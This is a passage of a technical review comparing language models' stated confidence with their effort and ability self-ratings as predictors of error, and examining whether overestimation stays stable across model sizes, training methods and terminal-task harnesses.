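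The models ranged from Llama 3.2 3B to large commercial systems such as Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 38 tasks covered eight areas: coding, mathematics, science, multilingual reasoning, understanding the world, understanding people, known weaknesses of language models, and traditional language tasks. The standard tasks came from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and the hard tasks came from newer benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam. Each area had an average of about 400 questions at each difficulty level.

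Each model answered a question and then gave its ratings. The researchers asked how much effort the model had expended rather than how much the task required, because they wanted it to rate its own performance and not only the task's difficulty. The prompt didn't define effort or ability any further. The researchers treat the ratings as signals that may predict errors and take no position on whether a model monitors its own work.

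### How well the ratings discriminate

Ratings of effort or ability usually distinguished right answers from wrong ones best. On standard tasks, the AUROC of a model's best rating, out of seven, was higher than that of its confidence by an average of 10.1 percentage points for commercial models and 8.4 for open ones. On hard tasks, the average gains were 6.7 and 8.9 points.

These figures overstate what a user would gain, because the researchers picked the best of the seven ratings after seeing the results, while a user has to choose one in advance. Confidence was one of the seven, so the reported gain could never be negative.

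Another analysis allows a fairer comparison because it combined the results from all the models and calculated AUROC for 17 overlapping categories of task. The average was 0.664 for confidence and 0.682 for effort, a difference of only about 0.02, although effort scored higher in 13 of the 17 categories. Choosing the best rating for each category after seeing the results raised the average to 0.710.

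The advantage also varied between models. The researchers sorted the tasks into categories in five different ways. For GPT-5.2 mini, confidence did better than effort on average in all five, by 2 to 5 points. For the version of Qwen 3 30B without extended reasoning, effort did better in all five, by 9 to 15 points.

### Adding effort to confidence

Even if effort is only slightly better than confidence alone, it may contain different information. To test this, the researchers predicted each model's successes by logistic regression, first from confidence alone and then from confidence and one other rating. They measured the improvement with McFadden's pseudo-R²:

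pseudo-R² = 1 − L(prediction) / L(constant)

L is the logarithm of the probability that a prediction assigns to the observed results, and the constant prediction gives every question the same chance of success. Suppose L is −600 for the constant prediction, −540 for a prediction based on confidence alone, and −480 for one based on both confidence and effort. The pseudo-R² is then 0.10 with confidence alone and 0.20 with both, so adding effort raises it by 0.10. According to the paper, a value of 0.2 usually represents an excellent fit.

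Adding effort to confidence improved the fit more than adding any other single rating. In open models, effort improved the fit by up to 0.11 on standard tasks and 0.14 on hard ones. In commercial models, the gains were below 0.05 on standard tasks but larger on hard ones, where ability improved the fit by 0.115 for Claude. Adding all six ratings to confidence improved the fit by up to 0.17.

More flexible methods improved AUROC more. On standard tasks, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, raised AUROC over confidence alone by 5 points for commercial models and 11 for open ones. On hard tasks, the gains were 11 and 17 points. Averaging the seven ratings lowered AUROC by 7 to 12 points, so the ratings are useful together only if they are weighted differently.

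The researchers evaluated the combinations by cross-validation, fitting them on four-fifths of the questions and testing them on the rest. If questions from one task appeared in both parts, the trees could learn to identify the task from its pattern of ratings and predict its usual success rate. Some of the gain might then disappear on a new kind of task, and holding out whole tasks would show how much.

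### Comparison with more elaborate confidence prompts

A better prompt might improve confidence ratings enough to make the effort and ability ratings unnecessary. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested four models with three prompts from earlier research, using a small selection of the standard tasks. One prompt asked the model to reason step by step before answering. Another asked for a confidence rating for each step as well as an overall one. The last asked for four candidate answers, each with its own confidence rating.

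For GPT-5.2 mini, the ordinary ability rating had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.88 for confidence stated step by step and 0.89 for confidence with four candidates. For Claude, the ability rating was the best measure, also at 0.89. The elaborate prompts improved the confidence measure for the two open models, but the effort rating still had a much higher AUROC, at 0.89 for the Qwen model and 0.83 for the Llama model. Asking for an effort or ability rating adds only one short question, whereas the elaborate prompts make the model write out its reasoning or several answers.

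These high scores partly reflect the choice of tasks, since pooling easy and hard tasks inflates AUROC. Average accuracy on the selected tasks ranged from 4% for pronouncing Japanese characters to 89% for questions about cause and effect.

The ratings discriminate much less well within a single task than across many. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the AUROC of the best rating for each combination of model and task. It gave an estimate of about 0.64 for tasks that required conceptual knowledge, which were the majority. This estimate is somewhat inflated, because the best of seven ratings will often beat 0.5 by chance when a task has only a few dozen questions. The AUROC across many tasks is relevant to a general assistant that receives varied requests, but someone who uses a model for one kind of task can expect a result closer to the single-task estimate.

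### Reasoning and recall

Effort was generally the better measure on tasks that required reasoning, while confidence and ability were better when the model mainly had to recall a fact. Three language models outside the main experiment sorted the tasks by the kind of thinking involved, and a majority vote decided the category, though the models agreed only moderately. The table shows AUROC for seven of the 17 categories.

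| Kind of task | Confidence | Effort | Best rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.856 (ability) |
| Judging against a standard | 0.735 | 0.600 | 0.771 (ability) |
| Fast, intuitive thinking | 0.697 | 0.665 | 0.718 (ability) |
| Slow, deliberate thinking | 0.638 | 0.722 | 0.722 (effort) |
| Following a procedure | 0.681 | 0.769 | 0.769 (effort) |
| Mathematical reasoning | 0.592 | 0.624 | 0.624 (effort) |
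| Cause and effect | 0.587 | 0.540 | 0.600 (understanding) |

A plausible explanation is that hard reasoning takes more effort and leaves more room for error, so effort indicates a risk of failure. But recalling a fact takes little effort whether the answer is right or wrong.

The result for factual knowledge comes from only four tasks. One asks easy questions about chemical elements, while another, AA-Omniscience, asks hard factual questions that most of the models usually got wrong. This mix of easy and hard questions may explain much of the high AUROC, but the pattern also appears within single tasks. The best rating's AUROC was about 0.13 higher on pure recall tasks than on tasks requiring common sense, after an adjustment for accuracy, though this estimate depends on only three recall tasks.

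*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that confidence works well for recall. On 100 trivia questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement between repeated answers. The models made only nine and eight errors, so the exact values are uncertain. Asking about the same answers in equivalent words changed stated confidence by 4 to 8 points on average and moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a threshold of 80%.

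Effort ratings are not always better for reasoning tasks. On questions about cause and effect, they were barely better than guessing. When the researchers grouped the hard tasks by subject and compared the ratings for each model, confidence was most often the best rating in coding and mathematics. That seems to conflict with the table, where effort leads in mathematical reasoning, but the table groups the tasks differently and combines the ratings from all the models. Anyone who relies on a model for mathematics should therefore test both ratings on that model.

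### Average overestimation

Effort ratings also overestimated success much less than confidence did after min-max scaling. The table shows the signed gap in percentage points for each model.

| Model | Standard: effort | Standard: ability | Standard: confidence | Hard: effort | Hard: ability | Hard: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | +1.5 | +0.4 | +10.8 | +25.7 | +43.3 | +37.2 |
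| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −16.9 | −8.4 | −2.5 | −6.0 | +16.8 | +19.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.0 | +14.8 | +15.7 | +15.0 | +36.5 | +33.1 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | +1.8 | +10.0 | +10.2 | +8.5 | +33.3 | +34.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −11.6 | +15.3 | +25.2 | +6.4 | +42.9 | +49.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B (reasoning) | +5.7 | +14.6 | +16.5 | +13.3 | +32.3 | +33.6 |
| Qwen 3 30B (instruct) | −19.3 | +14.4 | +16.8 | −5.2 | +55.5 | +56.6 |
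| GPT-OSS 20B | +0.7 | +13.6 | +17.4 | +21.5 | +39.3 | +42.0 |
| Phi 4 14B | +8.2 | +24.1 | +35.6 | +21.2 | +43.0 | +52.1 |
| Qwen 3 4B (reasoning) | +14.7 | +14.5 | +22.3 | +27.7 | +27.7 | +34.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B (instruct) | +4.7 | +36.8 | +40.8 | +17.4 | +59.8 | +62.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +5.4 | +19.4 | +37.0 | +8.6 | +39.8 | +53.4 |
| Average size of gap | 7.8 | 15.5 | 20.9 | 14.7 | 39.2 | 42.4 |

Effort had a smaller gap than confidence for all twelve models on hard tasks and for ten of them on standard tasks. The exceptions were Claude, whose confidence was almost exactly right on average, and the instruct version of Qwen 3 30B. Their effort ratings implied success rates that were 17 and 19 points too low, respectively.

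These gaps depend as much on how the ratings are converted as on the ratings themselves. In the invented example at the start of this section, using min-max scaling instead of the full scale changed the gap by 8 points, which is as large as effort's average gap on standard tasks. An 8-point change is far too small to explain the difference between effort and confidence on hard tasks, but it could change the sign of effort's gap for several models.

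### Whether effort has the lowest calibration error

The paper's other results contradict its claim that effort had the lowest ECE for all models on both sets of tasks. ECE can't be smaller than the size of the signed gap, so it must be at least 0.169 for Claude's effort ratings on standard tasks. ECE also can't be larger than the square root of Murphy's calibration error, because an average distance never exceeds the root of the average squared distance. The calibration error of Claude's confidence was 0.007, so the ECE of its confidence was at most about 0.08. The ECE of its effort ratings was therefore at least twice as large.

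By the same reasoning, the ECE of Qwen 3 30B (instruct) is at least 0.193 for its effort ratings and at most about 0.17 for its confidence. These limits assume that both statistics use the same groups of ratings. The paper's groups differ slightly between the two, but that is unlikely to explain a difference as large as Claude's.

Effort ratings had a lower calibration error than confidence in ten of the twelve models on standard tasks and in eleven on hard ones. The exception on hard tasks was the reasoning version of Qwen 3 4B, where the two errors were nearly equal (0.157 for effort and 0.150 for confidence).

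### Whether effort benefits from staying near the middle

The pleasantness ratings show that a rating can have a low calibration error just because it stays near the middle of the scale. A converted rating of 50% can't be more than 50 points from any success rate, and it is fairly close for a model that succeeds about half the time.

Effort could benefit in the same way. In a related test on the hard tasks, six of the models had to answer every question, and their accuracy ranged from 27% to 52%. A constant report of 50% would have differed from their success rates by about 16 points on average. For the same six models, the average gap was about 12 points for effort and 34 for confidence. The comparison is approximate because the related test left out some of the hard tasks, but it suggests that a rating could get most of effort's advantage over confidence in average gap on hard tasks just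 by avoiding the top of the scale.

A constant report has no resolution, but effort had the highest average resolution of the seven ratings. The table shows averages over the twelve models.

| Rating | Standard: calibration error | Standard: resolution | Hard: calibration error | Hard: resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Ability | 0.034 | 0.015 | 0.175 | 0.027 |
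| Confidence | 0.059 | 0.011 | 0.202 | 0.020 |
| Pleasantness | 0.032 | 0.008 | 0.107 | 0.013 |

Pleasantness had lower resolution than confidence, as expected from ratings that stay near the middle of the scale. Effort did better than confidence on both measures, so where its ratings fall on the scale can't be the whole explanation. Effort had higher resolution than confidence for every model on hard tasks and for all but two on standard tasks. In those two cases, confidence had slightly higher resolution for GPT-5.2 mini and much higher resolution for Qwen 3 4B (reasoning).

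On these averages, effort's Brier score before recalibration was better than confidence's by about 0.05 on standard tasks and 0.19 on hard ones. If recalibration removed all the calibration error from both, only the difference in resolution would remain, about 0.01 on standard tasks and 0.03 on hard ones. A user who can recalibrate confidence on known results would therefore see roughly four-fifths of effort's lead disappear on standard tasks, and more on hard ones.

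Confidence may have lower resolution because it varies too little. Across all models, 37.3% of confidence ratings were 10 out of 10, while only 6.0% of effort ratings were 1, the equivalent end of the effort scale. The problem can be worse in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

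Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that confidence ratings discriminated better on tasks where they varied more (a correlation of 0.32). Effort ratings showed almost no such relationship (0.04), so they seem to remain useful even on tasks where they vary little.

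## Whether the error stays the same across model sizes

Users often replace a large model with a smaller, cheaper one from the same family. If both models overestimate their success by the same amount, a correction fitted to one also works for the other. In most published comparisons, however, the amounts differ. Larger models usually overestimate less, mainly because they succeed more often but state about the same probabilities as smaller ones.

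### How to test for stability

A self-report is stable across model sizes if its signed gap stays the same when a smaller or larger model replaces the original. A fair test takes several sizes from one family, gives them the same tasks and prompts, and measures

change in gap = gap of the larger model − gap of the smaller model

A stable error can still be large. The table shows two invented ratings, in percentage points.

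| Rating | Gap, smaller model | Gap, larger model | Average size of gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +30 | +30 | 30 | 0 |
| B | +8 | −12 | 10 | −20 |

Rating A overestimates success by an average of 30 points in both models, so subtracting 30 points, a correction fitted to the smaller model, also removes the larger model's average error. Rating B has a smaller average error at each size, but it overestimates success by 8 points in the smaller model and underestimates it by 12 in the larger one. Subtracting 8 points therefore corrects the smaller model but moves the larger model's error from −12 to −20.

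Absolute gaps can hide a change in the direction of the error. If the signed gap for a rating goes from +10 in a smaller model to −10 in a larger one, the absolute gap is 10 for both, and a graph of absolute gaps against model size shows a flat line.

The change in gap needs a confidence interval, based on the task-by-task differences between the two models' values of p − y. Suppose the change is −4 points on 400 tasks, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error is 0.6 / √400 = 0.03, or 3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −10 to +2 points. This interval includes both zero and a drop of nearly 10 points, so the data don't establish whether the gap changed or stayed stable. To support a claim of stability, a researcher can choose in advance the largest harmless change, such as 5 points either way, and check that the whole interval lies within that range.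 With the same standard deviation, this takes at least 550 tasks, even if the measured change is zero.

The change can also be split into two parts:

change in gap = change in average stated probability − change in success rate

If a larger model's success rate is 20 percentage points higher, the gap between its reported probability of success and its actual success rate stays the same only if the reported probability is also 20 points higher. If the reported probability is 80% at every model size, the gap changes as the success rate changes.

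Ideally, the models being compared differ only in size. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) uses Llama 2 for this reason. Meta trained the versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters separately, on the same data and in the same way. Combining sizes from later Llama versions would have mixed the effects of size and different training. Size can also be ambiguous. The two Llama 4 models differ in total parameters, but both use 17 billion at a time.

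Rai and colleagues also require two models to have the same accuracy at each level of confidence, which is stricter than requiring an equal average gap. If a large model is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 90%, and its replacement is right only 70% of the time at that confidence, users of the replacement will be misled even if the two models have the same overall accuracy. Llama 2 failed this test on two text-classification tasks because calibration differed substantially between sizes, and neither larger nor smaller models were consistently better calibrated. The confidence figures came from models fine-tuned to choose among fixed labels, so the result may not carry over to probabilities that a model states in words.

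### Effort ratings within model families

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude from a graph of average absolute gaps against model size that effort is the rating whose error is most stable across sizes. Effort has the smallest gap at most sizes. On standard tasks, the gaps for confidence and ability shrink towards effort's as models grow, while on hard tasks the gap for confidence stays large. This is good evidence that effort's error is small at most sizes, but it doesn't establish that the error stays the same across sizes.

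The signed gaps allow a more direct test. The twelve models include three pairs in which both models come from the same family but differ in size. The table shows how many percentage points the gap changes from the smaller model to the larger one.

| Pair | Tasks | Effort | Ability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3B to 70B | Standard | +5.4 to −11.6 (−17.0) | +19.4 to +15.3 (−4.1) | +37.0 to +25.2 (−11.8) |
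| Qwen 3 instruct, 4B to 30B | Standard | +4.7 to −19.3 (−24.0) | +36.8 to +14.4 (−22.4) | +40.8 to +16.8 (−24.0) |
| Qwen 3 reasoning, 4B to 30B | Standard | +14.7 to +5.7 (−9.0) | +14.5 to +14.6 (+0.1) | +22.3 to +16.5 (−5.8) |
| Llama, 3B to 70B | Hard | +8.6 to +6.4 (−2.2) | +39.8 to +42.9 (+3.1) | +53.4 to +49.2 (−4.2) |
| Qwen 3 instruct, 4B to 30B | Hard | +17.4 to −5.2 (−22.6) | +59.8 to +55.5 (−4.3) | +62.9 to +56.6 (−6.3) |
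| Qwen 3 reasoning, 4B to 30B | Hard | +27.7 to +13.3 (−14.4) | +27.7 to +32.3 (+4.6) | +34.7 to +33.6 (−1.1) |

The gap for effort changed more than the gap for confidence in four of the six comparisons, by the same amount in one, and by less in one. On standard tasks, the gap changed on average by 17 points for effort and 14 for confidence. On hard tasks, it changed on average by 13 points for effort and 4 for confidence. Like invented rating A, confidence on hard tasks has a very large error that hardly changes with model size. For the Qwen instruct models on hard tasks, applying a correction fitted to the smaller model would leave the larger model's confidence 6 points too low and its effort-based estimate 23 points too low.

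On standard tasks, the gap for effort changed sign and grew in magnitude from the smaller to the larger model in the Llama and Qwen instruct pairs. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's error was four times as large as the 4-billion-parameter model's, and in the opposite direction. On hard tasks, the Qwen pair's absolute gap fell by 12 points, while its signed gap fell by nearly 23.

On standard tasks, the gap for ability was the steadiest of the three. It moved 9 points on average, and nearly all of that movement came from the Qwen instruct pair.

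Some evidence favours effort for someone who moves between unrelated models. Across all twelve models, regardless of family, the signed gap varies slightly less for effort than for confidence. Its standard deviation is 10.3 points for effort and 12.5 for confidence on standard tasks, and 10.9 and 12.5 on hard tasks. The difference in variation is far smaller than the difference in the average size of the gaps.

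The within-family comparisons also have weaknesses. The Llama pair compares a version 3.2 model with a version 3.3 model, so the differences may come from training as well as size. In every pair, the smaller model is one of the three whose effort ratings didn't fall as confidence and ability rose, which suggests that small and large models use the effort scale differently.

Min-max scaling may also cause part of the change in the effort gap across model sizes, because it depends on each model's own highest and lowest ratings. Suppose a small model's effort ratings run from 1 to 10 and a large model's from 1 to 8. A rating of 4 converts to 67% for the small model and 57% for the large one, so the gap would change by 10 points even if both models typically gave a 4. Using the fixed ends of the scale, 1 and 10, for every model would remove this problem.

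The published signed gaps have no confidence intervals. Each difficulty level has roughly 3,200 questions, so if the questions were independent, the change in gap between model sizes would vary by chance by only about 2 points either way. But the questions come from only 38 tasks across both levels, and a different selection of tasks could produce a different change.

### How the ratings themselves change with size

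If larger models are more capable, they should rate the same tasks as easier. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested this by correlating ratings with model size.

| Rating | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.25 | −0.08 |
| Effort | −0.45 | −0.25 |
| Ability | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Understanding | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Self-esteem | −0.54 | −0.47 |

Larger models reported less effort and more ability, but their confidence was only weakly related to size. The researchers take this as a sign that effort ratings depend on what each model can do, not just on the task. That would help keep the gap between estimated and actual success stable, because the two would rise together. But a correlation shows only the direction and consistency of the change, and the gap is stable only if both rise by the same number of points.

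A strong correlation between a rating and model size isn't evidence of good self-assessment. Self-esteem ratings correlate most strongly with size on both sets of tasks, with larger models giving lower ratings, but they are among the least useful for predicting success.

The overall pattern is also missing from the pairs in the previous table. Effort and confidence ratings were given for the same answers, so the success rate changed by the same amount for both. Any difference in how their gaps changed must come from the ratings or their rescaling. If effort ratings responded more strongly to model size, the effort-based estimate should usually have risen relative to the confidence-based one, but this happened only for the Llama pair on hard tasks. The overall correlation may reflect differences between families more than differences in size, or the rescaling may have hidden the effect within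 families.

The paper reports that all of these correlations are significant at p < 0.001, which overstates the evidence about size. A correlation of −0.08 needs about 1,700 observations to reach that level, so the test must have counted individual answers rather than models. With the twelve models as the observations, even effort's correlation of −0.45 would have a p-value of about 0.14. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also don't disclose the sizes of the three commercial models, so their place on a size scale is uncertain.

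### Rising accuracy and steady confidence

Shen gives better evidence about the effect of model size because it tests five versions of Qwen2.5 on the same questions with the same prompt. The table gives their accuracy and the ECE of their stated confidence before any correction.

| Qwen2.5 model | Science: accuracy | Science: ECE | Misconceptions: accuracy | Misconceptions: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
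| 0.5B | 33.7% | 0.497 | 22.4% | 0.631 |
| 1.5B | 66.5% | 0.210 | 42.9% | 0.412 |
| 3B | 75.0% | 0.229 | 59.0% | 0.389 |
| 7B | 87.9% | 0.043 | 69.2% | 0.211 |
| 14B | 91.8% | 0.023 | 78.5% | 0.129 |

The smallest model was right about a third of the time on science questions, and its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It must therefore have overestimated at nearly every level of confidence, so its ECE and its signed gap were almost the same, about 50 points. A signed gap can't be larger than the ECE, so the largest model's signed gap was at most 2 points. By the test above, stated confidence in this family is very unstable across model sizes.

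The gap between confidence and accuracy narrowed almost entirely because accuracy rose. Across all eleven models in the study, which also included Llama and Gemma, the median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% on both sets of questions. Larger models were more accurate than small ones but no more cautious. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, describes the same pattern in earlier research on language models, where calibration tends to improve with size, but mostly through higher accuracy.

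Shen writes that ECE fell as accuracy rose, but the table contains an exception. From 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, accuracy on science questions rose by 8.5 points and ECE also rose slightly. That is possible only if, at some levels, the larger model's stated confidence rose by at least as much as its accuracy.

A smaller gap in a larger model also does not guarantee better discrimination between correct and incorrect answers. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly with an ECE of 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509, close to the chance level of 0.5. Among the Qwen models, the AUROC on those questions rose from 0.522 at the smallest size to 0.655 at the largest, which is a modest improvement compared with the fall in ECE.

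Shen tested directly whether one correction can serve several models. The test applied temperature scaling, which has one adjustable number, to the 14 combinations of model and question set where that method could work. The average ECE after correction was 0.157 with one setting for all 14, 0.155 with a separate setting for each question set, and 0.072 with a separate setting for each combination. Shen concludes that knowing the model halves the error. However, the study did not test a separate setting for each model alone, so the benefit may depend on knowing both the model and the question set.

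The change can go in the opposite direction on other tasks. Michael and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 on their age-at-death questions. The 8-billion-parameter model stated 59.9% confidence on average and had a 48.4% chance of being right, so it overestimated by 11.5 points. The 70-billion-parameter model overestimated by 18.5 points, because it was 5 points more accurate but 12 points more confident.

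The order was reversed on the study's easy questions, where only the 8-billion-parameter model overestimated its success. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes a similar result that Wen and colleagues found earlier, where small models were overconfident at all difficulty levels and larger ones were underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. A claim that the gap shrinks or stays the same as models get larger therefore applies only to a particular range of difficulty.

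### Training at a fixed size

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) shows that training can determine whether calibration changes with model size. The study used several methods to train Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics. The table covers the base models before this training and two of the methods, GRPO and RLCR. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, here rewards correct answers. RLCR also rewards confidence that matches the results.

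| Training | 1.7B: accuracy / ECE | 4B: accuracy / ECE | 8B: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% / 0.531 | 42.5% / 0.468 | 44.0% / 0.474 |
| GRPO | 46.0% / 0.391 | 66.0% / 0.221 | 71.7% / 0.174 |
| RLCR | 49.4% / 0.145 | 66.3% / 0.186 | 68.2% / 0.167 |

With GRPO, the ECE fell by more than half from the smallest model to the largest. With RLCR, it stayed between 0.145 and 0.186, even though accuracy rose by 19 points. If the GRPO models' errors were all overestimates, their average stated confidence would have been about 85%, 88% and 89%, the same nearly constant level that Shen found. The RLCR results suggest that calibration error can stay fairly steady across a model family if training ties confidence to results. However, ECE doesn't distinguish overestimation from underestimation, so similar values could hide a change from one to the other. The table shows only one training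 run for each size, and another run could give somewhat different figures.

Other studies, which measure confidence by something other than a stated probability, find no simple effect of size. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), models judged whether their own answers were correct. The judgments were more reliable in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model than in a 1.5-billion one, but an 8-billion DeepSeek model differed in reliability from the 7-billion Qwen model despite their similar size. The paper warns that a few sizes per family can't establish a general law. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) measured confidence by repeated sampling on questions about medical images and found that larger models were no less overconfident.

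### Three models on terminal tasks

Suvarna and colleagues compared small and large models on long tasks, using the in-advance predictions described earlier. The two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, have 9 billion parameters each. Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training for terminal work. The large model, GLM-5.2, has 744 billion parameters but uses only 40 billion at a time, so it is about 83 times as large as the small models by total parameters and about 4 times as large by parameters in use.

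The models attempted 100 tasks from OpenThoughts-TBLite, a benchmark designed to be manageable for small models, and the 89 tasks of the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each stated probability in the table is the published success rate plus the published gap.

| Benchmark | Model | Stated probability | Success rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBLite | Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 42% | +38 |
| TBLite | Tmax-9B | 77% | 55% | +22 |
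| TBLite | GLM-5.2 | 86% | 73% | +13 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen3.5-9B | 63% | 22% | +41 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Tmax-9B | 56% | 32% | +24 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GLM-5.2 | 77% | 62% | +15 |

On TBLite, the three models' predictions differed by up to 9 points, while their success rates differed by up to 31. GLM-5.2 predicted 6 points more success than Qwen3.5-9B and achieved 31 points more, so the two models' gaps between predicted and actual success differed by 25 points. On the harder benchmark, GLM-5.2 predicted 15 points more success than Qwen3.5-9B and achieved 41 points more.

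Some of this shrinkage was unavoidable because stated probabilities can't exceed 100%. A model that succeeds 73% of the time can overestimate by at most 27 points. To match Qwen3.5-9B's gap on TBLite, GLM-5.2 would have had to predict 111% success. A comparison is more informative when the tasks are hard enough that the larger model could overestimate by as much as the smaller one. Terminal-Bench 2.1 nearly meets this condition. GLM-5.2 could have overestimated by up to 38 points there, but it overestimated by 15.

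Further training reduced the gap considerably without a change in model size. Tmax-9B and the model it was trained from both have 9 billion parameters, but Tmax-9B's gap was 16 points smaller on TBLite and 17 points smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.1. On TBLite, 13 of the 16 points came from more successes and 3 from lower predictions. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, 10 of the 17 points came from more successes and 7 from lower predictions. Tmax-9B's gap differed from that of the far larger GLM-5.2 by only 9 points on each benchmark.

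The predictions followed the difficulty of the benchmark much more closely than the ability of the model. From TBLite to Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell by 20 points and its average prediction fell by 17. The same two drops were 24 and 22 points for Tmax-9B, and 11 and 9 points for GLM-5.2. The gap between prediction and success rate grew by only 2 or 3 points for each model, but it differed far more from one model to another.

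The Brier scores on TBLite, which were 0.40 for Qwen3.5-9B, 0.30 for Tmax-9B and 0.21 for GLM-5.2, put an upper limit on the uncertainty of the gaps, because the variance of a model's task-by-task errors can't exceed its Brier score minus its squared gap. If the models' errors are unrelated, the 25-point difference between Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 has a margin of at most about 13 points either way, and the 16-point difference between Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B has one of at most about 14. Neither difference is likely to be due to the choice of tasks. The 9-point difference between Tmax-9B and GLM-5.2 could be, although it appeared on both benchmarks.

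The Brier scores also show that a separate correction for each model would remove most of the avoidable error. Subtracting each model's average gap on TBLite would lower the scores to about 0.26, 0.25 and 0.19, close to those of constant reports (0.24, 0.25 and 0.20). A correction fitted to GLM-5.2 would still leave Qwen3.5-9B's predictions 25 points too high. Even with separate corrections, the predictions would be little help in choosing tasks, because they would hardly improve on a constant report.

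The difference between models also depends on the harness. The models made their predictions without knowing which harness they would use, so the same predictions can be compared with results from all four harnesses the researchers tried on TBLite. Depending on the harness, Qwen3.5-9B's gap between predicted and actual success would be 27 to 42 points larger than GLM-5.2's. With the terminus-2 harness, GLM-5.2 succeeded 84% of the time and its gap would almost disappear, while Qwen3.5-9B's would be about 40 points. The small models had larger gaps with every harness, but a measured change in gap reflects the whole set-up, including the harness.

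The study can't test whether the error is stable across model sizes, because GLM-5.2 comes from a different developer and family. The study's results are good evidence that users can't assume overestimation will stay the same when they swap one of these models for another, but the results don't show how much of the difference is due to size.

### Trends within commercial families

Barkan and colleagues tested more models per family. Overestimation on BigCodeBench fell with capability in the Claude family but not in Llama or GPT. It fell with each more capable model across at least five Claude models, and the chance of five gaps in random order doing so is 1 in 120.

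These are trends in capability, which is related to size but not the same thing. The researchers ordered the models by their average score on four benchmarks. Each family spans several generations, so a newer model may have better training as well as a different size. The Claude models, for example, run from Haiku 3.5 to Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes, so the Claude and GPT results can't be reordered by parameter count.

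Ranking the models this way also makes a downward trend more likely. One of the four benchmarks used for the ranking is BigCodeBench itself, so models that succeed more often on these problems tend to rank higher, and a higher success rate narrows the gap between predicted and actual success unless the predictions rise too. This could explain part of the improvement in Claude models. It also makes the lack of a trend in the other two families more surprising, because their predictions must have risen with their success often enough to cancel the expected fall.

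## What the self-reports respond to

Calibration measured on one set of tasks will hold on another only if the information behind the reports predicts success equally well on both. A model may report a high chance of success because the task looks easy, because it would give the same answer every time, or because it has some indication that this particular answer is correct. Most of the evidence suggests that difficulty and consistency influence the reports more than correctness itself does.

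### Difficulty, consistency and correctness

These signals are hard to tell apart because models usually answer easy questions both consistently and correctly. The invented cases below show where they differ.

| Question looks | Repeated answers | This answer | Report based on difficulty | Report based on consistency | Report based on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Always the same | Right | Low | High | High |
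| Easy | Vary | Right | High | Low | High |
| Easy | Always the same | Wrong | High | High | Low |

If reports follow difficulty, different models should rank tasks similarly, and replacing a strong model with a weak one should hardly change the reports. The weak model would then overestimate its success more, as the small models did on Suvarna and colleagues' terminal tasks. Reports based on consistency would adjust better to each model's ability, because a weaker model's answers tend to vary more, but they would be too high wherever a model repeats its mistakes. Only reports based on correctness would distinguish right answers from wrong ones when the questions are equally hard and the model answers them equally consistently.

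### Agreement between models

Bhattacharyya and colleagues ranked the tasks by each model's average rating and measured how well the twelve models' rankings agreed, using Kendall's W:

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

Here m is the number of models and n the number of tasks. S is the sum of the squared differences between each task's total rank across all models and the average of these totals. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

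The models largely agree on which tasks take effort. W for their effort rankings was 0.83 on standard tasks and 0.81 on hard ones, compared with 0.57 and 0.58 for confidence. With twelve models, a W of 0.83 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.81 between two models' rankings, and a W of 0.57 to about 0.53.

The researchers suggest that effort ratings may follow a general signal of difficulty, or may just differ more from task to task, which makes the rankings more reliable. They favour the second explanation because effort ratings vary more across task types and model sizes. But both explanations could be true. Larger differences between ratings reduce the effect of noise on a ranking, but they can't make models agree unless the models already order the tasks similarly.

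Tasks that are hard for one model are often hard for others, so agreement alone doesn't show that the ratings don't reflect the model's own performance. However, effort, ability, understanding and confidence ratings all discriminated better in subject areas where the tasks varied more in difficulty (correlations of 0.47 to 0.54), as expected if much of their information is about difficulty.

### Controls for length and difficulty

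To test for simpler explanations, Bhattacharyya and colleagues predicted each model's successes from a set of control variables, then added one rating and measured the improvement in fit using the pseudo-R² described earlier.

One set of controls was the length of the prompt and the response. For the other, Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the twelve models, rated the difficulty of every question from 1 to 10, once for a typical language model and once for a typical college graduate. The table shows how much each rating improved the fit, averaged over the twelve models.

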